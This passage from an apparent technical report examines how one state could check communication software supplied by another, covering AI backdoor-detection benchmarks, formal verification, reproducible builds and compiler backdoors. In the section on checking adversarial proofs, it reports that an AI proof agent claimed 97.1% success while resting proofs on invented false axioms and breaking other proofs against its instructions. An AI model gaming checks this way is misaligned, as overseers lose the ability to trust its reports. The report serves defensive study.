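The American defence research agency DARPA faced this limitation on a much larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' AI systems searched real open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The software contained 63 known faults, most of which the organizers had written by hand and modelled on past flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the ones in curl were "all rather straight forward and not hidden". To prove it had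 found a fault, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally. A program that leaks a key through its padding doesn't crash, so a high score is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about sabotage.

State B could make its own test harder by running a small underhanded contest. Its programmers would get several weeks, permission to rewrite whole sections, and a prize if their fault survived the review. State B should then calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of fault and plan around the lowest rate, since State A will presumably look for the kind of fault that reviewers miss most often.

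### AI systems that look for backdoors

AI models can already find some backdoors without the source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source server programs and gave AI models the binaries, along with tools that turn machine instructions back into rough source code. In most tasks, the model had to name the function that contained the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing model in February 2026, succeeded in 49% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro in 44%. On clean binaries, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

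A skilled person could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily. One made a program run any command that arrived in a certain kind of network packet. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the line that ran the command, but treated the code as a normal feature without checking where the command came from.

Quesma, the company behind the test, keeps a ranking called *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* In it, a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. Newer models have since come out and probably do better. If State B thought there was a 50% chance of a backdoor and had only Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer to go by, an alarm would raise its estimate to about 74%, and a clean result would lower it to only 38%.

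Source code is easier for models to read, but they make similar errors. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested American and Chinese models on flaws that people had already found. Alibaba's Qwen matched Claude Opus 4.6 in a test on single functions, but the models struggled with another flaw when they had to search an entire file. DeepSeek's model identified the right function in all eight runs of one test, but at least once it described the bug correctly and then concluded that the code was safe. State B's reviewers should therefore ask a model to list every place where incoming data reaches a risky operation, and judge each one themselves.

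Kokkonis and colleagues got better results with Lily, a tool that doesn't use a language model. It compares a new version of a program with the previous one. For ten minutes it sends the new version many varied inputs and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and didn't occur in the old one. Lily detected 90% of backdoors in individual changes and 83% in full releases, with false alarm rates of 0.2% and 4.3%.

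Lily can't assess the first version of State A's program because there is no earlier version to compare it with. It would probably also miss a leak through padding, since a program that already sends messages can hide a key in one without making a new kind of request. It would be more useful for checking later updates.

False alarms matter less in a short program. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) warned in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that when flaws are rare, almost every alarm is false unless the test is extremely accurate. Suppose State A's program has 200 functions, one of them rigged, and an AI reviewer catches a rigged function 80% of the time but also flags 5% of the clean ones. State B can expect about ten false alarms, which its experts could check by hand within days. In an operating system with a million functions, the same reviewer would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

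### Whose AI reviewer to use

Each state should use its own AI reviewer. State A could train a model to miss its own fault, and if it ran the model for State B, it would also see all of State B's questions. Even if State B used a public model that nobody had tampered with, State A could test planted faults on the same model until it found one the model missed. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt malware to public models in this way, and see a need for private models that run on the defender's own computers. State B's detection rate with a public model may therefore overstate how many of State A's faults it would catch. State B would do better to train a model further in secret and never reveal its instructions.

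Adding a second model has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 samples of code for ordinary bugs. All five found something in 55 of the samples, and none found anything in 19. Combining two models mostly added false alarms.

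The same problem affects states that have AI models write their separate programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently. Mixing different models worked better than using one model repeatedly, but no mixture beat the best single model.

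Changing how the models search may help more. PentesterLab (2026) described an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects and let them divide up the work through a shared forum. These agents found many flaws that separately assigned agents had missed. The two methods' findings overlapped surprisingly little, so State B could use both.

State B could also download a model made in State A's country and run it on an isolated computer. State B can check any flaw the model reports, but should not be reassured if the model reports none.

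State B learns almost nothing from an announcement that State A's AI examined the program and found no faults. State A could have rigged the model, or run twenty reviews and published the only one that found nothing. If State A also releases the model and the instructions, State B can repeat the review, but then State B is relying on its own run.

State B doesn't need to trust whoever reports a flaw if the report includes a message that triggers it, because State B can send that message to its own copy of the software. Dolan-Gavitt applied this principle to AI reviewers by requiring evidence that ordinary software can check. One method is to hide a random string where no attacker should be able to reach it. The two states could put such a string in place of the secret key in a test copy, and anyone who recovered it from the outgoing messages would prove that the program leaks. A review that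 finds no flaws provides no comparable evidence unless it produces a mathematical proof that both states can check by computer.

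## Proving that the code meets its specification

In formal verification, specialists write the specification in a precise logical language and prove mathematically that the program follows it for every possible input, including all 16-byte sequences, which are too many for State B to test one by one.

State B reads the specification and runs a proof checker, which confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones. State B doesn't have to read the proof itself, which may be far longer than the program. The core of one checker, HOL Light, has only about 400 lines, according to the developers of s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic routines for cryptography. It contains three axioms and ten rules, one of which derives a = c from a = b and b = c. Every HOL Light proof has to pass through these rules, and since 2003 nobody has found an error in them that would let a false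 proof through.

State A can therefore write the proof itself. If it has planted a fault that breaks the specification, no valid proof exists, however innocent the fault looks.

### Proving a comparison of two tags

State A's program must compare the 16-byte authentication tag on each message with the tag it calculates itself. An ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who could measure the difference would find the correct tag byte by byte, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts. A constant-time comparison prevents this by always checking the whole tag.

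Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, found a bug in a routine of this kind. It treats the data as 16-bit numbers, so a tag would be eight of them. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
difference = 0
for each position i:
    difference = difference OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
answer = last 8 bits of ((difference - 1) >> 8)
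```

XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and OR keeps any 1s, so `difference` stays at 0 only if all the numbers match. The last line should turn 0 into 255, meaning "equal", and everything else into 0. It subtracts 1, which turns 0 into a row of 32 ones, and `>> 8` then drops the last eight bits.

A proof that the routine works takes four steps:

1. State the property. For any two lists of the same length, the answer is 255 if they are equal and 0 if they are not.
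2. Annotate the loop with a statement that stays true throughout: after i steps, `difference` is 0 exactly when the first i numbers match. Some tools need this inside the program, but Ho and colleagues keep it in separate files and leave the code as the programmers wrote it.
3. Generate the proof obligations, the smaller statements that together imply the property. The annotation must be true before the first step, and each step must keep it true. No step may read past the end of either list. The last line must give the right answer for every value of `difference`.
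4. Check each obligation.

The first three obligations hold, but the one about the last line fails. If `difference` is 65,535, subtracting 1 and dropping the lowest eight bits leaves 255, so the routine returns "equal". The same happens for every value from 65,281 up, and two unrelated 16-byte tags produce such a value about 97% of the time. In State A's program, this bug would let nearly every random forgery through. A tester who changed only the lowest bit of one number would still get the right answer. Writing `>> 16` instead of `>> 8` fixes the bug, and the tools of Ho and colleagues then prove the routine correct automatically.

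### Four different claims

People call software "verified" when they have proved quite different things about it. The corrected comparison always gives the right answer, but so does one that stops at the first difference and leaks the tag through its timing. State B needs to ask which of these claims State A has proved:

| Claim | What it excludes in the message program | Tools that can prove it |
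| --- | --- | --- |
| The code computes the right result | Accepting a forged tag | Lean, F*, HOL Light, Verus |
| It stays within its own memory | Overwriting memory when a message is too long | CBMC for C, the Rust compiler for most Rust code, HOL Light for machine code |
| Its timing doesn't depend on secrets | Revealing how much of a guessed tag is right | HOL Light for machine code, EasyCrypt for programs in the Jasmin language |
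| The protocol resists an attacker | Replaying a genuine warning from March in June | ProVerif, Tamarin, EasyCrypt, Lean |

One project may combine several tools. Amazon Web Services (2026) uses CBMC to prove that the C code in its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA handles memory safely, but these proofs don't show that the code computes the right result. For the parts in assembly, a human-readable form of machine code, it uses HOL Light to prove that the code computes the right result, handles memory safely and runs in constant time.

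Proofs about timing have to cover the machine code, because a compiler can undo a programmer's precautions. For example, once `difference` is all ones, the remaining numbers can't change it, so the compiler might add an early exit. Bernstein (2025) warned in *Fast, constant-time, correct* that researchers keep finding cases in which compilers add such branches. For s2n-bignum, Amazon's developers prove that secrets affect neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses used, and that the code never uses instructions known to vary in speed, such as division. The processor could still leak information through its power use or clock speed.

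Proofs about a protocol assume an attacker who can read, delay, change and repeat every message. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable and shows that no sequence of actions gives the attacker what it wants. A computational proof puts an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. Neither kind of proof would have revealed the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, because both assume the underlying mathematics is sound.

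### Why correct output is not enough

Suppose State A proves that any text an officer in State B types appears unchanged on the screen in State A's capital. A program that hides pieces of State B's key in the padding would satisfy this theorem, because the text would still arrive intact.

A typical correctness proof for s2n-bignum compares the computer's memory before and after a routine runs. The developers point out that such a proof, on its own, doesn't rule out a routine reading memory it shouldn't, or changing memory and then restoring it. If a network card copied the altered memory before it was restored, a secret could leave the computer without affecting the final result. Amazon's developers now prove separately that each routine its main cryptographic library uses reads and writes only in the areas its specification lists.

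The developers of seL4, the small kernel proposed for CATALINK, claim to have proved that its binary implements the specified behaviour "and nothing more", so the kernel can take only actions that the specification allows. But this helps only if the specification is strict. If State A's specification allows any bytes as padding, it also allows encrypted pieces of a key, and the proof will still succeed.

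State B should therefore ask for a theorem that fixes every byte the program sends:

`bytes sent = format(key, counter, clock, text)`

The theorem must cover the program's whole run and rule out any output beyond what the specification allows, whether to the network, the disk or another program. The message format described earlier makes this possible because it fully determines what the program sends.

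Proving that deleted drafts do not leak requires a theorem about pairs of runs. The theorem must state that if the officer sends the same text at the same time in both runs, everything that leaves the program is identical, whatever the officer typed and deleted beforehand. It must also cover the time at which each message leaves, because delays could leak information about the drafts.

### From person-years to dollars per line

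Until recently, proofs like these took too much work for most projects. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) put the kernel's first correctness proof at 11 person-years. The team wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification half as long should need about a quarter of the work. Proofs also need updating when the code changes. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009.

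Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, explained that researchers and doctoral students also spent many years writing the cryptographic library HACL*. The library, whose code Firefox and Linux use, consists of 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. A tool turns these into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. EverCrypt offers this code and other verified assembly through a single interface that picks the fastest version for each processor. Ho and colleagues noted that its users commonly kept their own unverified code for choosing a version. Jasmin programmers write code close to assembly themselves, and the Jasmin compiler has its own proof of correctness.

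AI models have made proofs much faster and cheaper to produce. When Ho and colleagues began verifying code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, one arithmetic component of ML-KEM took them about six months. An AI agent now takes about a week to specify, program and verify a whole new algorithm, and people then spend a few days reviewing the work. The proofs cost a few dollars per line of code. The project verified 16,680 lines of Rust against 2,827 lines of core specification. At that ratio, State A's program would have about 850 lines of specification, though code that handles messages may need more or less specification per line than code that does arithmetic.

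Sun, Fong and colleagues built an AI system, CryptoProver, and tried it on Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), they reported that it wrote the proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, while the library's original verification had taken three people five months. They caution against comparing the two efforts directly, because people had already given the AI the top-level specifications, a library of mathematical facts and the order in which to prove things.

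The largest projects now cover whole protocols. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal's protocol for the unmodified machine code of its reference library. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The technical report puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines, while the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million". A government that checks the proof by machine doesn't need to know which figure is right, but it should examine the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proof assumes are correct.

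That is five times the length of State A's program, but State B may still do better to rely on a processor description than to read the program, because its suspicion of State A mostly concerns what State A wrote. The description can come from a third party, be reused for many programs, and be tested against real processors.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gave their combined length. Readers can learn little from these numbers about what the proofs cover. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives an example in which a computer-checked proof shows that a small test program never crashes, although the library it calls has a memory fault. The library's read function limits each request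 to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. The test program reads only once, from the beginning, where the two lengths are equal. If another program reads a 100-byte message in pieces of 64, the second read runs 28 bytes past the end.

### Checking a proof that an adversary wrote

Proofs written by AI agents can mislead. An early version of CryptoProver reported proving 97.1% of what it had to. Sun and colleagues audited the result and found that 11 proofs rested on axioms the AI had invented, ten of them false. One stated that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on a curve. Five other proofs caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The AI's instructions had forbidden both, but no program enforced those instructions. The only rule enforced by a program, a ban on changing the specification, held in all 451 rounds. The current version automatically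 rejects new axioms, weakened specifications and several other tricks.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes similar failures, including a comparison that passed because a wrong file name left it with no files to compare. These agents weren't working for a hostile government, but State A could cause the same failures deliberately. State B should therefore write its own acceptance checks and keep them out of State A's reach. The checks should confirm that the theorem is the agreed one, that it applies to the exact code in the signed package, that it uses no unexpected axioms, and that nobody has marked an unfinished step as accepted.

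State B also can't assume, as the s2n-bignum developers do, that the proof's author is honest. The developers think a bug in the software underneath HOL Light is unlikely to matter because someone would have to trigger it by accident, but State A could trigger it on purpose. Proof files can also contain programs that run during checking, and a malicious program might interfere with the checker.

Mathematicians dealt with the same problems in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, without anyone having to read those lines. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's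 mathematical library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof, which contains only logical steps and can't run hidden code. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the export. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. State B could check State A's proof in the same way, using its own checker as one of several. Vetting the statement would be harder, because the specification would be new and hundreds of lines long.

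### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for the proof to mean what State B thinks it means. For State A's program, it includes:

- The specification. State B's experts have to read it, but they can also test it. Ho and colleagues write specifications that run as slow programs, compare their results with official examples, and prove general facts about them, such as that decryption reverses encryption.
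- The conditions of use. The proof of the tag comparison assumes two lists of equal length. If unverified code calls the routine with a shorter list, the proof guarantees nothing.
- The checker. A small core like HOL Light's is easy to examine. Verus, which CryptoProver uses, relies on a much larger automatic solver, so State B would have to trust more code.
- The translation to executable code. Ho and colleagues trust the Rust compiler and the tools that turn Rust into Lean. seL4's developers removed the C compiler from their trusted base by using a separate tool to prove that the binary matches the C code. The proofs for Signal and s2n-bignum are about machine code from the start, though somebody still has to confirm that the computer runs those exact bytes.
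- The hardware model, a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does. Amazon's developers test theirs by running random instructions on the model and on real processors, for 30 minutes with every change. The model leaves out speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need, and which attackers have used to steal secrets.

Some code may also lie outside the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly in the ARM version and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. seL4's developers also assume that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. State B's reviewers can read the unproved code by hand because the developers identify where it is.

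### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026, two companies fought publicly over libcrux, a Rust library from Cryspen whose proofs covered less than its users might have thought. Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH all use it. An advertisement that Bernstein quoted had promised that formal verification gave the highest assurance that libcrux was "safe to use and free of bugs".

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these nine mixed up the order of bytes on some processors and caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), also found that the library's ML-DSA code skipped one of the required checks on signatures. Cryspen fixed this in March and credited the finder.

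Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings in February. He argued that verification had worked where Cryspen had applied it, and that bugs had repeatedly turned up in the unverified code around it. He admitted introducing one of them, in a part that his own machines never ran. He wrote that the developers of HACL* had twice found errors in the specifications in nine years. He said Cryspen was revising its documentation to state more precisely what it had proved, and that no one had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

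Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) responded the same day by describing three errors in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. One specification rounded incorrectly, so decompressing 0 gave 832 instead of 0 in one case. Another left out a step of the encryption. The third error was a statement that numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit into a single bit. A proof checker would have rejected it, but the build settings made it accept slow proofs unchecked, and no automatic process ever turned the checks on. Cryspen's status page still listed that part as fully verified.

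In all three cases the running code was correct, which partly supports Bhargavan. But this was due to careful programming and testing, since nobody had completed the proofs that would have exposed the disagreement. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified library and found the same types of problem in both, but the developers differed in how clearly they documented the gaps and how regularly they ran the proofs.

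State B should run every proof itself, with all shortcuts turned off, because it can't rely on a status page from State A. It should then break the program on purpose to see whether the checker reports an error. If it changes `>> 16` back to `>> 8` in the tag comparison and the proof still passes, the proof doesn't cover that line.

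## Building the same program independently

State B may now be satisfied with State A's source code, but its computer will run a binary. The most direct way to check that the binary came from that source code is to compile the code again and see whether the result is a bit-for-bit identical file. Britain's Huawei centre took years to manage this.

State B could protect itself from the twenty extra lines in the earlier example by running only a binary it compiled itself, but comparing the two states' binaries is still useful. If the states build on separate machines and get the same file, nobody has tampered with just one of those machines. Both states can also use the matching hash later to confirm which program a computer is running.

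### Why the same source code gives different binaries

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets an identical file. Many builds aren't, because the tools record details of the machine they run on. As Mullvad's *Reproducible Builds* explains for the company's own Android app, the output must not contain anything that depends on when or where someone built it. These are the usual causes:

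| What differs | How it gets into the binary | How to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The compiler inserts the date if the source code asks for it, and archives store the date of each file | Set an agreed date in a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which many tools use instead of the clock |
| File order | The build script takes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files by an agreed rule |
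| Folder names | Error messages and debugging data contain paths such as `/home/li/msg` | Build in a folder with an agreed name |
| Compiler version | Another version arranges the instructions differently | Record the hash of every tool and use only those copies |
| Chance | Some tools pick random names, or take results in the order in which parallel jobs finish | Fix the random numbers and run the jobs one at a time |
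| Embedded signatures | Only the holder of the signing key can produce them | Compare the unsigned files and attach the signatures afterwards |

Even "alphabetical order" needs a definition, since a machine set to Chinese may sort file names differently from one set to English.

The Reproducible Builds project, a group of free software developers, makes tools for finding such causes. Its July report (Reproducible Builds, 2026) describes two of them. The first, disorderfs, deliberately makes a file system behave unpredictably, so that a build that depends on file order fails early. The second, diffoscope, compares two files that should match and shows where they differ. For a program as short as State A's, removing all the causes should take days rather than months.

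### Committing to a hash before seeing the other one

The two states can then compare their builds in five steps:

1. They fix the inputs. Both record the hashes of the source package and of every tool in the toolchain, and write down the agreed date, folder name, language setting and build command.
2. Each state builds the program in its own facility, on computers it bought itself, with no network connection. It does this on two machines, so that it finds its own inconsistencies first.
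3. Each state calculates the hash of its binary, H, and draws a secret random number, r, of 256 bits. It sends the other state a commitment, C.
4. When both commitments have arrived, each state reveals its H and r, and the other recalculates C to check them.
5. If the two values of H match, both states sign a record of the result. Each installs the binary it built itself.

The commitment is another hash:

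`C = SHA-256(name of the state, H, r)`

Suppose State A has built its binary with the twenty extra lines, and the hash begins with 7c1e. The hash of State B's honest build begins with b204. If State B reads out its hash first, State A can claim that it got b204 too, and State B would count this as independent confirmation. With commitments, State A has to choose a hash before it sees State B's. If it commits to 7c1e, the next step exposes the mismatch. It could also build the clean version and commit to b204, but then its rigged file won't match the record that both states sign.

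C must include both r and the name. Without r, State A could calculate the commitments for b204 and 7c1e and see which one State B had sent. Without the name, State A could send State B's own commitment back, wait for State B to reveal H and r, and repeat them.

A state that wants to sabotage the channel can still commit to a made-up hash and declare a mismatch. The rules should therefore require each state to hand over the binary behind its hash whenever the two hashes differ.

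Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, does not use commitments. Its builders publish signed lists of hashes in a shared repository and, under the project's instructions, run the comparison once at least one other person has uploaded a list. A lazy builder could copy an earlier list. This hardly matters with dozens of builders, because one honest builder can expose a false hash, but if there are only two and one copies the other, only one build has taken place.

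### Tracing a mismatch

Suppose the two hashes differ. The engineers first check the inputs and find that both states used source packages with the same hash and compilers with the same hash. Each state then repeats its build and gets the same result as before. Finally, the two states exchange their binaries, which contain no secrets, and compare them with diffoscope.

The files are equally long and differ in two bytes. One contains the text "6.12.41" where the other has "6.12.57". These are the versions of the Linux kernel on the two states' build machines, and a line in State A's build script had copied them into the program. The May report by Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a real case of this in a Debian package called condor. It also describes a case where the search tool grep matched on one rebuilding server but not on another person's. Grep's build downloads translations from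 the internet, and these can change between builds. The second step above cuts the network connection to prevent this.

State A deletes the line from its script. This changes the package, so the reviewers check the change and both states record the new hash. The states then build and commit again. They accept the kernel version as the full, innocent explanation only if the new files match exactly. If even one byte still differs, they keep looking for the cause.

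Suppose instead that State A's file is 412 bytes longer, and the extra bytes are instructions in the function that pads short messages. A date or a folder name wouldn't add instructions there. A different compiler version might, but it would normally change functions throughout the program, and both states had recorded the compiler's hash. State B should keep the file as evidence, have specialists work out what the instructions do, and ask State A to repeat the build in front of witnesses from both sides.

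Even a small difference can be harmful. Changing one bit can raise the program's 512-byte limit to 33,280 bytes, and all normal messages would still work.

In *guix* (2025), a proposed change to Bitcoin Core's build scripts, the developer willcl-ark explained that `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` might already have a value on a builder's machine. One script used that value without warning, so a setting meant to prevent one kind of mismatch between builds caused another. After the fix, willcl-ark and a second builder posted identical lists of 29 hashes, covering versions for eight kinds of computer. willcl-ark's build took 93 minutes.

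### How many programs build reproducibly

Debian has made reproducibility a condition for its next release, which it expects in 2027. *Bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that new packages can't enter "testing", the collection from which the release will come, unless Debian's servers can reproduce them. Updates that make an existing package unreproducible are also held back. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, added that developers can ask for exceptions.

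Two tests give different figures for how much of Debian is reproducible. The first is a stress test, in which a server builds each package twice under different conditions. Reproducible Builds counted 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible on its dashboard in June 2026. In the second test, servers use the record of an original build to try to recreate the exact files that Debian distributes. Borisov, in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, put that figure at over 98% in May. Gevers considers the second test the one that matters to users, and only this test can reveal tampering with Debian's own build machines. State A would want the stress test while it is still writing the program, and both states need the second test for the binary they install.

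Software outside such well-organized collections is much harder to reproduce. The July report by Reproducible Builds summarizes work by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues on 12,180 popular Python releases. Depending on the rebuilding tool, 15.4% or 19.1% of the rebuilt packages were identical to the published ones. Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, are even harder to reproduce. In a study by Oreofe Solarin that Reproducible Builds (2026) covered in February, just over half of 2,000 projects produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes to the set-up.

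Most of these differences are probably innocent. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) examined 34,005 packages in four collections, and counted files as matching if they were identical or differed only in non-executable parts such as dates and documentation. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the collection. The biggest obstacle was identifying which version of the source code the publisher had used. State A and State B avoid this problem by recording the package's hash before the review.

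The two governments should also refuse the looser standard, which allows some differences between builds. Somebody has to write the program that decides which differences to ignore, and an adversary will look for a place to hide something among them. Signal shows how these exceptions accumulate. Anyone has been able to rebuild its Android app since March 2016 (moxie0, 2016, *Reproducible Signal builds for Android*), but in 2025 Google's Play Store began adding attributes to some of the app's files, which broke the comparison. Signal developer Greyson Parrelli had hesitated to adapt the comparison script because that would make it harder to read (Reproducible Builds, October 2025). Signal has since changed the script to skip "extra harmless metadata added by the Play Store". Governments that deliver the program themselves, without an app store, can insist on identical files.

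Reproducible programs can also stop being reproducible. F-Droid, a collection of free Android apps, rebuilds apps from source before publishing them. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% were still reproducible. Three quarters of the failed builds lacked a component that was no longer available. Each state should therefore store a complete copy of the toolchain with the source code, or it may be unable to repeat the comparison after a patch five years later.

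### How often outsiders rebuild and compare

A reproducible build protects people only if someone other than the supplier repeats it. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) observed in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that "only very few independent verifiers exist", although much important software is reproducible.

Bitcoin Core is the best-known exception. For each release, volunteers compile the program in an environment managed by Guix, a tool that gives everyone the same compiler and libraries. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* describes dozens of independent builders, some of whom don't work on the code. Kaburu, an outsider, reproduced version 31.0 on an ordinary Linux system and then explained the process in *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*. The builders first compare unsigned files, then attach the signatures that Windows and macOS require and compare again.

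In 2021, two members of the team behind Tor Browser, which hides its users' location, built each release, compared the results by hand and investigated any mismatch, according to the Tor Project's *Questions about Tor reproducibility*. The team wanted more people to take part, and an updater that would check that several trusted builders had confirmed a release before installing it. In the Tor Project's *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release*, a developer suspected that many users don't know they can rebuild the browser.

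Debian's servers rebuild packages automatically. A new demonstration goes further by installing each package only if two independent rebuilders confirm it, according to the June report by Reproducible Builds (2026). The same report describes how DevGuard, which makes security software, comes close to what two states would do. It builds its programs on both GitHub, an American platform, and a German government platform, then compares the hashes. However, one organization runs both builds, whereas State A and State B would each have a strong motive to expose the other.

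Mismatches are also so common in large software collections that they don't cause alarm. In the notes from Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, developers called this a practical problem and listed the Linux kernel and the compiler GCC among the unreliable packages. Two governments auditing a single short program can investigate every mismatch.

### Public logs of released binaries

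A supplier can publish a clean binary for everyone and secretly send one target an altered version. The target's computer would accept it because the supplier's signature is genuine. Someone who rebuilds only the public version would never see the altered one.

A public log makes it much harder for a supplier to give only some users a special version of the program. The supplier enters the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read and nobody can alter afterwards, and each computer refuses to install a binary whose hash isn't listed. The supplier would therefore have to log the special version too, and others would notice a release they never received.

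Such logs usually hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. If someone changes an old entry, the root changes too. Showing that a file is among a million entries takes only 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

Google has kept a log of the official system software for its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026), and modelled it on the public logs of website certificates. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* extended the idea to the company's Android apps released after 1 May 2026, so that people could detect any "one-off" version. Google doesn't publish the source code of many of these apps, so outsiders can check that everyone gets the same binary but not what it does.

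A log's operator might also show one target a different log. Users can catch this by comparing roots, and some people now run such checks for everyone. The October 2025 report by Reproducible Builds describes a service by Andrew Ayer that monitors the log for Go, the programming language of the CATALINK prototype. The service looks for inconsistent answers from the log and rebuilds the official Go tools from source.

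For a channel between two governments, the danger is that State A sends an update only to State B's backup site. The two states could keep a joint log and install only software that both have signed. The log would contain only hashes, so the code could stay private. They could compare the log's 32-byte root hash in their regular test messages. If all nine nuclear-armed states used CATALINK, a single shared log would make it hard for any state to give another a special version unnoticed.

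### The compiler that both states use

Reproducible builds can't expose a rigged compiler that both states use, so Bitcoin Magazine overstates their value when it calls them the antidote to rigged compilers. State A and State B have to use identical tools, as Bitcoin Core's builders do with a shared Guix environment, because otherwise their binaries wouldn't match. If the compiler inserts a backdoor, both binaries will contain it. The hashes will match, both commitments will check out, and the log will record the rigged binary as the approved one.

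Building on different kinds of computer would expose tampering that affects only one kind, but not a backdoor in the compiler's own code. State B should be especially wary if State A supplied the compiler along with the source code. If the two states used unrelated compilers instead, the compilers would translate the same 5,000 lines into different instructions, so the hashes would almost never match.

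## Checking the compiler for hidden backdoors

State B can't rule out a backdoor by also getting the compiler's source code and having its reviewers read it. The compiler on State B's machines is a binary built with an earlier compiler, and a backdoor can pass from one compiler binary to the next without appearing in the source code.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this attack in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. It became famous ten years later, when Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how he had carried it out in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer find.

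### A backdoor that survives rebuilding

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. As a result, a binary can contain information that its source code lacks. Thompson gave the harmless example of `\v`, which in C stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add support for `\v` to a compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 into its source code and compiles it. The new binary translates `\v` correctly, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with `\v`. From then on, each new binary gets the number from the previous one, and the source code no longer contains it.

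A backdoor can travel in the same way. Suppose State A makes two additions to a compiler. The first checks whether the compiler is translating the message program and, if so, adds the twenty lines that hide State B's key in the padding. The second checks whether it is translating the compiler's own source code and, if so, puts both additions into the result. It can do this because a program can carry a complete copy of its own text. The attack then works like this:

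1. State A writes both additions into the compiler's source code, compiles it with an honest compiler and gets a rigged binary.
2. State A deletes the additions, so the source code is clean again.
3. State A compiles the clean source code with the rigged binary. The second addition goes to work, and the new compiler, the first generation, is rigged too. State A gives it to State B.
4. State B reads the source code, finds nothing wrong and rebuilds the compiler to be safe. It uses the binary from State A to do so, and gets a second generation that is also rigged.
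5. State B compiles the message program with its fresh compiler. The result leaks the key.
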